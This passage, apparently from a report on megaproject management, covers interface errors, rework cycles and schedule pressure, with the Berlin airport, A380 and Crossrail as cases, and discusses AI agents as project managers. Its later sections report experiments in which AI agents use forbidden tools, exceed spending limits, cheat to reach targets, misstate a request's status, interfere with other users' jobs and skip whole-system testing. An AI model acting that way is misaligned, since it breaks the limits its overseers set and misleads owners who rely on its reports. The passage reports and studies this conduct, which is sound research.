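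A single boundary, such as the one between a train and a platform, can involve all four. The gap has to be narrow enough, the doors must open only on the correct side, someone has to pay for the platform edge, and the train and platform designers need to use the same figure for the platform's height.

### Registers and matrices

Large projects usually track these boundaries in an interface register, which helps only with interfaces that someone has noticed. Each entry records the two parties, what has to match, the agreed value, the deadline for settling it, a named owner, and the test that will confirm it. For the tunnel clearance, the entry would name the tunnel contractor and the train maker, give the widest outline of a moving train, and set a deadline that falls before the contractor orders its boring machine.

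A design structure matrix helps people notice these errors. It lists the same packages down the side and across the top, in the order in which teams plan to design them. An X means the package in that row needs information from the package in that column.

| | Tunnels | Trains | Power | Signals | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tunnels** | – | X | X | | |
| **Trains** | | – | X | X | |
| **Power** | | X | – | | |
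| **Signals** | | X | | – | |
| **Stations** | | X | | | – |

Each of the four Xs to the right of the diagonal in this plan marks a guess, because a team needs information from a package that nobody has designed yet. The tunnel designers, for example, have to guess the size of the trains and the room that the overhead wires will need. If the project designs the trains first, the power supply second and the tunnels third, only two guesses remain. No order removes those two, because trains and power each need information from the other, and so do trains and signals. These teams have to work together, or agree on a value early and keep to it.

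### Why small error rates matter

A project with 40 work packages has 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 possible pairs of packages. Suppose one pair in ten has a real interface, which makes 78 interfaces, and each is independently right with probability p. The chance that all 78 are right is p^78, which is about 46 percent when p is 0.99 and about 92 percent when p is 0.999.

The risk of an interface error rises quickly with project size. If a project has 80 packages and one in ten pairs still share an interface, there are 316 interfaces. If each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 4 percent. Modular designs help mainly by reducing the number of interfaces.

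The calculation assumes that a mistake at one interface doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real projects often violate this assumption, since one outdated drawing can cause errors at five interfaces. The 0.99 is also only an illustration. The large overrun database doesn't record which interface failed, so it can't show what share of overruns comes from interface errors. Individual cases show how these errors happen, but not how common they are.

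### Berlin Brandenburg: what had to fit together

Berlin Brandenburg Airport was due to open on June 3, 2012. It began operating at the end of October 2020, according to Landtag Brandenburg's *Tätigkeitsbericht des Sonderausschusses BER* (2021), a report by the state parliament's committee on the airport. Fire protection, one of the airport's problems, illustrates every type of interface except perhaps the physical one.

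When a fire breaks out in a large terminal, fans must pull the smoke out while inlets elsewhere let in fresh air to replace it. Detectors must locate the fire, and a controller must then start the right fans and open the right inlets. A table called the fire control matrix lists which equipment should respond to a fire in each place.

The best short account of who owned these parts is a written answer that Klaus Wowereit, then Berlin's mayor, gave to the city's parliament in February 2013. Two Green members, Otto and Birk, had asked who was responsible for the "chaos" in the fire-protection hardware and software (*Wer ist für das Chaos bei der Hard- und Software*, 2012).

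Bosch supplied the fire alarm system, the emergency announcements and the controls for the escape doors. Siemens supplied the building automation, including the smoke-extraction control. The general planner, a consortium called pg bbi, was responsible for the fire control matrix, which had to suit the building and satisfy the approving authority. pg bbi also supervised construction and coordinated the contractors until the airport company dismissed it and took over supervision with its consultants.

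Someone was therefore formally responsible for the interfaces, and the contracts also obliged the firms and the site supervisors to coordinate, particularly there. But the contracts set no penalty if one firm's software failed to work with another's. The airport company still hadn't added any new agreement on this by February 2013, nine months after it called off the opening. The mayor's office noted that Bosch and Siemens, in their statements about the problems, had each covered only their own part of the work.

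The terminal had about 60 major systems in which software or controls played a role. That makes about 1,770 possible pairs, though the systems in most pairs presumably had little to do with each other.

### How the faults came to light

The fire-protection task force first met on February 29, 2012, three months before the planned opening on June 3, according to a federal government answer in the Bundestag, Germany's national parliament. The answer lists participants from the Brandenburg state chancellery, the local building authority, pg bbi and the airport company, along with a fire-protection expert, but nobody from Bosch or Siemens. On April 20 the airport's supervisory board still considered the opening date achievable, but the airport company postponed the opening in May.

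The board then set a new date of October 27, 2013. On December 7, 2012, it learned of problems controlling the fresh-air openings. By early January, hot-smoke tests had shown that the project needed extensive redesign, new programming and changes to the smoke-extraction equipment. The airport company couldn't finish this work in time, so it gave up the October date too. The tests covered the whole chain from detector to fan, so they exposed problems that separate acceptance tests of each firm's equipment might have missed.

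Changes during construction had made the chain harder to control. pg bbi designed the smoke extraction, and the airport company checked and approved it. Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin's *Mehrkosten und Probleme wegen Rauchabzugsanlage durch den Keller des BER Terminals*, another answer to the city's parliament, attributes the added complexity and cost of parts of the system to later revisions to the plans and changes on site. In February 2013 the airport's technical director told the supervisory board that nobody had a complete survey of what workers had built, and that the building differed considerably from the documents.

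### Two accounts of the same failure

Wowereit insisted in his answer that the interfaces between the Bosch components and the Siemens control were fully compatible and worked. According to another account from within the project, splitting the fresh-air controls between firms had proved unmanageable and produced incompatible systems.

Both accounts may be partly true. Two controllers can exchange every signal correctly and still open the wrong inlets, or open the right ones too slowly to clear the smoke. The functional interface then fails even though the information interface works, and an engineer who checked only whether the messages arrived would approve the system.

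The answer also calls for some caution as evidence of who was to blame, because it relied partly on information from the airport company. Berlin owned 37 percent of the company, which was in a lawsuit with the firms behind pg bbi. Both Berlin and the company had reasons to say that the equipment was compatible and that the planner had coordinated it badly.

Although the work was split between two firms, the airport eventually opened, so their systems could evidently be made to work together, but it took a long time. *BER 008 Matrix*, a later parliamentary answer, reports that the project had connected about 850 more rooms to the smoke-extraction and fresh-air systems in the previous year. Siemens was still programming the extraction control and Bosch the fire control matrix.

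### The A380's wiring

The best-known interface error on the Airbus A380 was a mismatch between design tools. By the usual account, engineers in Hamburg used an older version of the CATIA design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and the two versions didn't exchange data properly. Each office's design looked right on its own screens, but when workers in Toulouse installed the wiring, some harnesses were too short for their routes. The problem helped delay deliveries by about two years.

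### What a shared model could fix

AI agents seem well suited to preventing these errors. If every agent works from one live model of the project, nobody has to convert drawings from Hamburg for use in Toulouse. Agents could also compare all 780 pairs of packages every night, which no human team would do. If the nightly check caught nine errors in ten, the chance that a given interface is right would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, and the chance that all 78 are right would double from 46 to 92 percent.

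The model would have to describe what parts do as well as how they connect. Hosseini and Farid (2025), in *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects*, point out that an ordinary network diagram doesn't spell out what the parts do. A diagram of the Berlin terminal might show a line between a controller and an air inlet without stating that the controller has to open the inlet during a fire. Hosseini and Farid would build the model from statements of who does what to what, such as "the controller opens the inlet", and link those statements in sequence. They propose this as a common language for all the firms on a megaproject, but their case for it is theoretical and based on a literature review.

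A shared model also has to match the site. At the Berlin airport, the documents didn't match what had been built, so agents working from them would have agreed with each other and still been wrong about the building. Drones and cameras could keep the model up to date for visible work, but somebody has to record what is above a ceiling before workers close it.

The agents also have to use the shared information. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had three early models write systems-engineering documents for a military ground robot, to compare with those a team of human experts had already written for a training course. The researchers asked for 52 short passages in separate requests, each with the same description of the robot.

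The best set of passages came from an early version of Claude. A program that measures similarity between texts scored it 0.99 out of 1 against the experts' writing, but the content was not nearly that close. In one passage, Claude set the target cost of a single robot at $383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.6 million. In another, it put the cost of buying and running the whole fleet at $25 million, while the experts' figure was $3.5 billion. Each passage read like professional work, and a reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing them.

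Another request concerned the robot's links with other forces. In the description, the robot would mark a target with a laser so that an AC-130 gunship could attack it. The experts therefore set a 10-second limit for making contact with the gunship. Claude had the necessary information but left out this external interface, and instead specified data sharing between unmanned vehicles over 10 kilometers.

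Those models are several generations old, and the detailed comparison covers only one case. A current agent would probably not price a small robot at $383 million. How the error arose still matters, because a megaproject is too big for one request and agents will have to divide the work.

### Teams of agents check the whole less often

Dividing work among agents creates interfaces between them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classification called MAST, which sorts the failures of early agent teams into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. Models have since improved, but newer agent teams still fail in similar ways.

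The most useful evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared one agent with a team of nine on the same software tasks. The team's manager split each job into eight modules and assigned each module to a coder. All nine agents ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

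Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model works alone or from how a team did on a different task.

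With Mythos Preview, a team of agents was less likely than an agent working alone to run the finished program and see what it did, even though in a team of nine, any member could do so. Teams also noticed harm less often, and when they did notice it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents decided that the problem belonged to someone else's module. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The statements from Bosch and Siemens about their own parts of the fire system look rather similar.

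Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether this behavior explained the gap. On average across five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. After they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

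Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having a reviewer approve each module didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat on the sepsis task. The following changes did more:

- Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points.
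- Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points. Teams didn't test any more than before, so the document probably just made each coder more cautious.
- Doing both raised it by 32 points.

These tasks measured a choice between safety and cost, not whether two parts fit together. For example, a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved money. The finding that carries over to construction is that agents who are each responsible for one module tend not to test the whole. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

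The safety lead's authority would be hard to reproduce on a building site. In the experiment, the lead could open another agent's file and correct it. At Berlin, an engineer with the same authority could have made Siemens alter its controller because of a fault that began in Bosch's system. An owner would have to write that power into both contracts and decide who approves the changes and who pays for them.

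### When every firm brings its own agent

All nine agents in that experiment had the same goal, but on a megaproject the tunnel contractor and the train maker would probably each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this arrangement in four simulated settings. Each user had a separate agent, and the users' requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator agent that served every user.

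The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a share of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | One coordinator | Separate agents that can exchange messages | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | Firmer instructions on booking, which raised the result to 95% |
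| Software changes before a release | 92% | 81% | A team lead and a stated order of priority, which raised the result to 97% |

The shared computing budget is probably the closest match to a construction site, where contractors compete for a crane or a single access road. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, but that would be unlikely to satisfy a contractor who had lost a crane booking.

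Poor communication explains only some of the failures. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, timing mattered more. One user always had a special request. The agent that placed the order had been sent this request in at least 94 percent of runs, but had the message in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with and without a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honored the request in 73 percent of reruns with the rule and 46 percent without it. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference here, although team leads had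 worked well elsewhere.

The message rule would be easy to copy. A procurement system could block an order for tunnel segments until the ordering agent had opened every pending change to the tunnel's interfaces. It's less clear that the other remedies would work among real firms. A team lead that ranks jobs by value needs everyone to accept its ranking, and a contractor ranked last has a financial reason to reject it.

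These results support giving one agent, or one firm, responsibility for the whole project. But none of the experiments involved physical work, and their longest tasks were tiny compared with building a railway.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Running every agent on one model may avoid these conflicts, but the agents may then make the same mistaken assumption. Suppose one agent designs the trains and another designs the platforms. If both assume the same platform height, the trains will fit the new platforms. But if the trains must also stop at older stations with a different platform height, both designs are wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

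Identical agents tend to make the same choice from the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out well. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. When each agent was also given a different number, the average rose to 7.25, apparently because the numbers gave otherwise identical agents a basis for choosing differently. When all nine were given the same number, the average fell to about 5. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers it received.

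Buying from several vendors reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs agreed about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, against 33 percent for random guessing. Among 349 models on a harder set, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Those models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, better agents will make fewer errors, and a larger proportion of those errors will be shared.

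*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when an event surprises everyone, even forecasters who reasoned separately are wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

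Shared mistakes change the earlier arithmetic in a way that could mislead an owner. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 78 interfaces depend on one assumption, which has a 99 percent chance of being right. Every interface is then right in 99 percent of projects, compared with 46 percent when errors are independent, but in the other 1 percent all 78 are wrong. The average is 0.78 errors per project in both cases. With the shared assumption, an owner would see many clean projects and then a disaster, as happens when risk has a fat tail.

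Shared mistakes also weaken checking. In the earlier example, a nightly check that caught nine in ten errors raised the chance of a faultless project to 92 percent. If the checking agent shared half of the designers' mistaken assumptions and missed every error that those shared assumptions caused, but still caught nine in ten of the others, the chance would be only 65 percent.

Before relying on one model to check another, an owner could measure how often the two make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The lower that share, the more useful one model is as a check on the other. An owner could run this test on old interface problems with known answers. For the most dangerous interfaces,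 a physical test like Berlin's hot smoke test is still better, because the way smoke moves doesn't depend on any model's assumptions.

### Interfaces outside the project

An AI project manager can't include every interface in its model, because some are with organizations it doesn't control or with the ground beneath the project.

A supplier builds a transformer to its own drawings and may move a bolt hole without telling anyone. A gas company decides when to relocate a pipe, and its records of where the pipe runs may be decades old. The safety authority has to approve the signals, as the building authority had to approve Berlin's fire control matrix, and it can ask for changes late in the project. Tunnel designers know the rock only where someone has drilled, so better software can't show them what lies between boreholes.

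Agents can still help at these boundaries. They can ask the gas company for its records a year earlier, notice that a supplier's new drawing differs from the last one, or prepare the documents a regulator will want. If suppliers and authorities adopt agents too, information might pass between them faster, but each agent would still answer to a different organization, as in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues.

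Suppose that 20 of the 78 interfaces are of this kind and stay at 0.99, while agents improve the other 58 to 0.999. The chance that all 78 are right rises from 46 to 77 percent. Perfecting the 58 would add only 5 more points. At that stage, the owner would probably gain more from extra boreholes and an early meeting with the gas company than from another agent to check the drawings.

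## Schedule pressure and rework

Rework is work that people do again because it was wrong or because the design changed. Interface errors, where two parts of a project don't fit together, are one cause. Others include a welder misreading a drawing or an owner deciding to move a wall. Rework makes projects late, and managers of late projects usually tell everyone to hurry, which tends to produce more rework.

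The standard account of this loop comes from system dynamics, a method for simulating processes that feed back on themselves. Kenneth Cooper published an early version in 1980, after using it in a legal dispute over a shipbuilding project, and in 2007 James Lyneis and David Ford surveyed the models that followed. Li, whose thesis builds one of the survey's models in software, reports that more than 50 lawsuits have relied on system dynamics and that all of them succeeded. Winning in court is a poor test of a model's accuracy, though, because a contractor usually hires a modeler to show that someone else caused the delays.

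### The rework cycle

The model sorts tasks into four groups: work to do, work done correctly, undiscovered rework and discovered rework. Suppose a crew completes P tasks a month and gets a fraction q of them right. Each month, qP tasks join the correct work and (1 − q)P join the undiscovered rework. The flawed tasks look finished, so everyone counts them that way. After a delay, an inspector or a later crew finds the flaws, and the first crew redoes the tasks with the same chance of getting them wrong.

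A project of N tasks therefore takes N attempts the first time round, N(1 − q) to redo the flawed tasks, N(1 − q)² to redo the flawed repairs, and so on:

total effort = N + N(1 − q) + N(1 − q)² + … = N/q

The project takes 1.25N if q is 0.8 and 1.67N if q is 0.6. A planner who counts each task once will budget for N.

A project can take longer than the total effort suggests, because nobody can fix a flaw before finding it. Suppose fitting out the imaginary rail line's tunnels takes 1,000 tasks, the crew can do 100 a month, q is 0.8, and each month's flaws surface five months later. The plan allows ten months.

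| End of month | Done correctly | Undiscovered rework | Known work left | Reported complete | Truly complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 11 | 880 | 100 | 20 | 98% | 88% |
| 16 | 960 | 20 | 20 | 98% | 96% |

At the end of month 10, the owner hears that the job is 90 percent complete, which suggests one more month of work. The job reaches 98 percent in month 11 and is still there at the end of month 16, because each month the crew redoes 20 tasks and 20 more flaws surface. Researchers call this the 90 percent syndrome. It can happen without anyone lying, unlike the inflated reports at V.C. Summer. It is expensive because a crew that could do 100 tasks a month has only 20 to do, and the owner either pays people to wait or lets them go and hopes to get them back.

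### Why hurrying can make a project later

A manager who falls behind can order overtime, bring in more workers, or start construction before the designers finish. Each of these can raise P at first, but each can also lower q. Tired workers make more mistakes. Crowded workers get in each other's way, like the 15 welders who finished only 70 joints a day. New workers don't know the job, and experienced ones have to stop and teach them. A crew that builds from unfinished drawings may follow them exactly and still have to tear out the work.

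Suppose overtime raises the tunnel crew's output from 100 tasks a month to 120 but lowers q, the share of tasks done correctly, from 0.8 to 0.6. Correct work falls from 80 tasks a month to 72, so the overtime slows the project down. It would help only if q stayed above two-thirds. The extra flaws take five months to surface. Until then, the manager sees only that reported progress has risen by 20 percent, and will probably order more overtime.

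These values of q are invented. Real values are hard to measure on a live project because that would require counting flaws nobody has found yet. The harm also depends on how long the pressure lasts, and a week of overtime before a road closure may do little harm.

Long hours are also associated with more injuries. In *The Impact of Overtime and Long Work Hours on Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2005), Dembe and colleagues followed nearly 11,000 Americans over 13 years and found a 61 percent higher injury rate in jobs with overtime than in jobs without it. The study covered every kind of work, not just construction, and jobs that demand overtime may be more dangerous for other reasons.

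Building faster than materials gain strength can kill workers. Fifty-one workers died at Willow Island, West Virginia, in 1978 when the top of an unfinished cooling tower collapsed along with the scaffolding attached to it. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards concluded that the newest concrete was not yet strong enough to carry the load.

### A model of a nuclear overrun

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much rework might add to the cost of a reactor. It tries to explain the gap between two cost models from the 1980s, rather than the costs of a particular plant. One model is of a well-run US reactor that cost $1.456 billion and took 72 months, and the other is of a reactor with median results that cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months. With interest, the cost gap is $1.31 billion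 in 1987 dollars. The August 2026 version attributes 47.7 percent of that gap to rework, 30.1 percent to low productivity on site, 18.2 percent to financing and 4.0 percent to late supplies.

Those percentages are less precise than they look. The model multiplies three rework factors: 1.127 for weak engineering, 1.063 for weak construction work, and 1.107 for starting to build before the design was complete. Their product is 1.327, so rework adds about a third to direct costs. In the rework cycle, this would correspond to a q of about 0.75. Forsyth and colleagues got the first two factors by assuming "medium" engineers and "medium-high" subcontractors, and worked backwards to find the third. They also assumed workers were 75 percent as productive as on the well-run project, based on reports from the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, where crews spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours for every hour of work they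 earned.

The schedule comes from a similar formula:

new duration = old duration × (0.3 × rework factor ÷ productivity + 0.7)

With the assumed inputs, the schedule grows from 72 months to 88.6, which accounts for 16.6 of the 26 extra months. The researchers attributed the other 9.4 months to late equipment because it was the only cause left in the model.

They also compared who caused the overrun with who received the money.

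| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% |

This split depends on the assumptions. Rating the subcontractors "medium" instead of "medium-high" raises their share of the blame from 26 to 38 percent. The regulator gets the blame for incomplete designs because US regulators often ordered changes during construction in the 1970s and 1980s. On a newer project, an owner who rushed to start might deserve some of that blame.

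The mismatch between payments and faults is more believable than its size. Creditors collect interest during delays they didn't cause, and a regulator can cause delays without being paid for them, so the other parties' payments are unlikely to match their faults. Under a fixed-price contract, the subcontractors in the model lose $61 million in profit because of other people's overruns, and might well sue. Under a cost-plus contract, which pays all costs plus a percentage, they lose nothing but have little reason to prevent rework.

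The same problem affects deadlines. A bonus for installing a roof by August 12 puts pressure on the roofing crew even if the walls are late. Forsyth and colleagues suggest instead paying the bonus if the crew installs the roof within seven days of the walls being ready. Tracking thousands of such conditions would be tedious for people, but an AI project manager could do it easily.

### Crossrail's fixed date

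London's Crossrail project, now the Elizabeth line, shows the effects a fixed opening date can have. The railway is about 73 miles long, with 26 miles of new tunnels and 10 new stations. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported in *Completing Crossrail* (2019) that the project had £14.8 billion of funding in 2010, including contingency. Crossrail Ltd, the company in charge of building the railway, and its public sponsors planned to open the line in December 2018.

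Construction Management's *NAO Crossrail delivery damaged public value* quotes the auditors' finding that this date "drove much of Crossrail's decision making". To meet it, contractors carried out many activities in parallel. Station contractors clashed with those installing equipment along the whole line, which caused design changes, delays and compensation payments. Global Construction Review's *Bad decisions and poor planning* reports that changes to designs and schedules affected most of the 36 main contracts and added more than £2.5 billion in costs between 2013 and 2018. In early 2018, the company also decided to start testing trains during construction, which the article counts as a bad decision.

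The project kept missing milestones, but managers still believed they could open on time and compressed the schedule further (National Audit Office, 2021). They didn't have a sufficiently detailed delivery plan until late 2018. In August of that year, four months before the planned opening, the company announced that it would miss the date.

Later events at Crossrail fit the rework cycle rather well. A new management team, which did not have to defend the old deadline, agreed a revised schedule and budget in April 2019. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail progress update* found that this plan was also unachievable, because the railway was further from complete than the company and its sponsors had understood. Some of the gap may have been work that nobody had started or counted, so it doesn't directly measure undiscovered rework. Funding reached £18.8 billion in December 2020, and the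 central section opened in May 2022, almost three and a half years late.

The auditors could not compare Crossrail with the same project run without a fixed opening date. Some of the clashes would probably have happened anyway on a project with 36 main contracts. But the fixed date explains why managers responded to each missed milestone by overlapping more work instead of postponing the opening.

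An AI project manager could have produced the detailed plan that Crossrail lacked, but it might also have made the deadline harder to abandon. If told to keep the December 2018 deadline, it could have responded to each missed milestone by searching thousands of sequences for one that still met that date, probably by overlapping more work and using up the remaining float. Human schedulers eventually run out of options and somebody has to tell the sponsors that the project will be late, but an agent that always finds another schedule could delay that news for months.

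### A tireless manager and a slow site

An agent can revise a design overnight, but construction crews can't carry out the changes that fast. They have to receive the new drawing, understand it, get different materials and perhaps undo finished work. Engineers also usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, and planners can't shorten that wait much without changing the mix or the design, even if robots do the building.

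Suppose the site can absorb 10 design changes a week and the agent issues 15, each a small improvement. After ten weeks, 50 changes are waiting, and a new one takes five weeks to reach the crew. In those five weeks, the crew builds parts that the agent has already redesigned. Even if the workers follow their drawings perfectly, q falls because the drawings are out of date.

People create backlogs like this too, but the effort of redrawing limits how often they change their minds. An agent removes most of that effort. It may also evaluate each change by its own benefit, such as 2 tons less steel, and ignore the disruption because no single change causes much of it. An owner could require the agent to weigh each change against the work it would undo and the confusion it would add, or let the agent issue changes only once a month. Both rules would sometimes delay a useful correction, so fixes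 for dangerous errors would need an exception.

This prediction is based on the arithmetic and on projects managed by people, because no known study has measured how many changes from an AI agent a large site can absorb.

### Agents under deadlines and targets

Agents don't get tired, so fatigue won't cause hurried mistakes in the planning work. But people under pressure also skip checks and break rules, and there is experimental evidence that agents do the same.

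*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in simulated office work. In one task, an agent had to send a software contract to one of three reviewers. Only the legal reviewer could look up the company's policies, but it had a backlog and said it would need several days. With a 12-hour deadline, the agent chose a different reviewer in 23 of 30 runs. When the researchers removed the time pressure from that decision, the number fell to 6 of 30, and detection of the contract's worst clause rose by 33 percentage points. An agent deciding who should check a tunnel lining could easily face the same choice between waiting for a specialist and using a generalist who is available sooner.

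In another of their tasks, agents handled a customer's request for a discount that nobody had approved, and removing pressure led them to send fewer emails, both correct and incorrect. With 18 days left in the quarter, they misstated the request's status in the final email in 9 of 30 runs, sent a correct email in 12, and sent none in 9. With 120 days left and no urgency in the background documents, they misstated the status in 5 runs, sent a correct email in 8, and sent none in 17. Construction work can also slow down without deadlines.

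Performance targets had a smaller effect. Five customer service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but together they could pay no more than $40 a quarter. Their individually permitted payments exceeded the shared limit in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure, and in 26 of 30 when warnings from managers and a threatening dashboard added to the pressure. In about two-thirds of the runs that went over the limit, the agent that crossed it could already see how much the others had paid. The added pressure didn't help the agents meet their response-time target. On a megaproject, several agents drawing small sums from one contingency fund could overspend it in the same way. After the researchers changed the workflow's controls, though, one model stayed within the $40 limit in all 20 new runs.

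*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher situation. It gave 12 models a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden one that worked, then sent increasingly urgent messages. Time was one of six kinds of pressure, which also included financial losses and threats to replace the agent. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the highest pressure level. When asked directly, they almost always said the tool was off limits.

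The increase probably overstates the effect of pressure. A model could take up to 12 turns before the first urgent message but up to 156 in the full test, so it had many more chances to give in. The scenarios also involved dangerous tasks in fields such as cybersecurity, whereas a construction agent would normally have a safe option that works, even if slowly.

Breaking rules under pressure can also make an agent look more successful to an owner who checks only results. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, although no train would arrive in time. The agent booked a flight "as an exception" when the request sounded urgent, but otherwise explained that no permitted route existed. Across the paper's tasks, GPT-4o's score for following rules fell from 71 to 55 percent under high pressure,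 while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent.

Jiang and Tang tried several remedies on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models. Repeating the rules prominently in GPT-4o's instructions didn't help, and neither did asking it to criticize its own plan before acting. Hiding signs of urgency from the part of the system that makes the plan reduced the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but reduced GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

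Newer evidence suggests that pressure isn't always the main problem. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, from November 2026, compared how often eight models broke rules when a user asked them to, when another party pressed them to, and when nobody did. It found no consistent order among the three. GPT-5.4 broke rules in 11.3, 9.4 and 11.4 percent of runs respectively. In one task with a limit on the size of a position, two models exceeded it more than 90 percent of the time when nobody had asked them to, but none of the eight did so when a user asked. The paper's explanation is that an agent pursuing a target can gradually stop following any rule that the target leaves out. If so, a calmly worded instruction to finish a tunnel by December could still lead an agent to skip inspections, unless the inspections counted as part of finishing.

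How often an AI agent cheats to reach a target also depends heavily on the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which cheating would help them reach a target. Claude Opus 4.7 never cheated in 80 runs, whereas Grok 4.20 cheated in 62.8 percent of its runs. Every version of the tasks had a target, so the results can't show how much of the cheating the targets caused. Upgrades also changed the rate unpredictably. It rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5, so an owner would need to repeat the test whenever a vendor replaced the model.

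A real time limit can harm an agent's work even if the agent follows every rule. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents different amounts of time to write software tests. With 60 seconds, their average pass rate was 10.5 percent in Java and 5.5 percent in Python, often because they ran out of time before they could run and repair the tests. Longer limits improved the results sharply. This problem is easy to avoid on a railway that takes ten years, because agents work quickly and tend to overestimate how long they will need.

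None of these experiments involved construction, and their percentages can't be converted into a value of q. But they make it unwise to assume that q would stay the same under pressure just because the manager is a machine. An owner could at least keep the opening date out of the instructions for any agent that inspects work, and not reward that agent for finishing early.

### The case for finishing the design first

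There is a fairly strong argument that agents could also reduce rework. *Forensic project management* repeats a figure that design causes more than 70 percent of the rework on construction and engineering projects. Owners often start building before the design is finished because waiting would take too long. If agents cut a year of design work to two months, an owner would lose much less by waiting. Agents could also check each drawing against all the others before construction began.

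The rework cycle can show what this might be worth. The earlier formula assumed that redoing a task costs the same as doing it the first time. A misplaced pipe under a concrete floor costs much more to move, while moving it on a drawing costs almost nothing. If each repair costs k times as much as the original task, then:

total effort = N × (1 + k(1 − q)/q)

| Situation | q | k | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
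| Hurried work, with later work covering the flaws | 0.6 | 3 | 3.00N |
| Normal work, with later work covering the flaws | 0.8 | 3 | 1.75N |
| Normal work, with flaws found before anything covers them | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25N |
| Finished design, with flaws found before anything covers them | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11N |

Finding flaws sooner also saves time when repairs take no more work than the original tasks. In the tunnel example, suppose flaws surface after one month instead of five and q is still 0.8. The crew does the same total work but truly completes 96 percent of the tasks by the end of month 12 instead of month 16. Progress reports also become more accurate. At the end of month 10, they would show 82 percent complete when the true figure was 80 percent. If a finished design also raised q to 0.9, the crew would truly complete 98 percent of the tasks by the end of month 11.

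The model by Forsyth and colleagues gives a rough limit on what agents could save by improving design. In it, weak engineering and incomplete design account for 79 percent of the cost of rework. If agents eliminated both, the $1.31 billion overrun would shrink by about 38 percent, or $490 million, plus some interest. That would be a very large saving for software, but well over half of the overrun would remain, including the costs of low productivity on site, subcontractors' mistakes and late equipment. Better design would probably reduce some of these costs too, since crews waste less time when their drawings are right.

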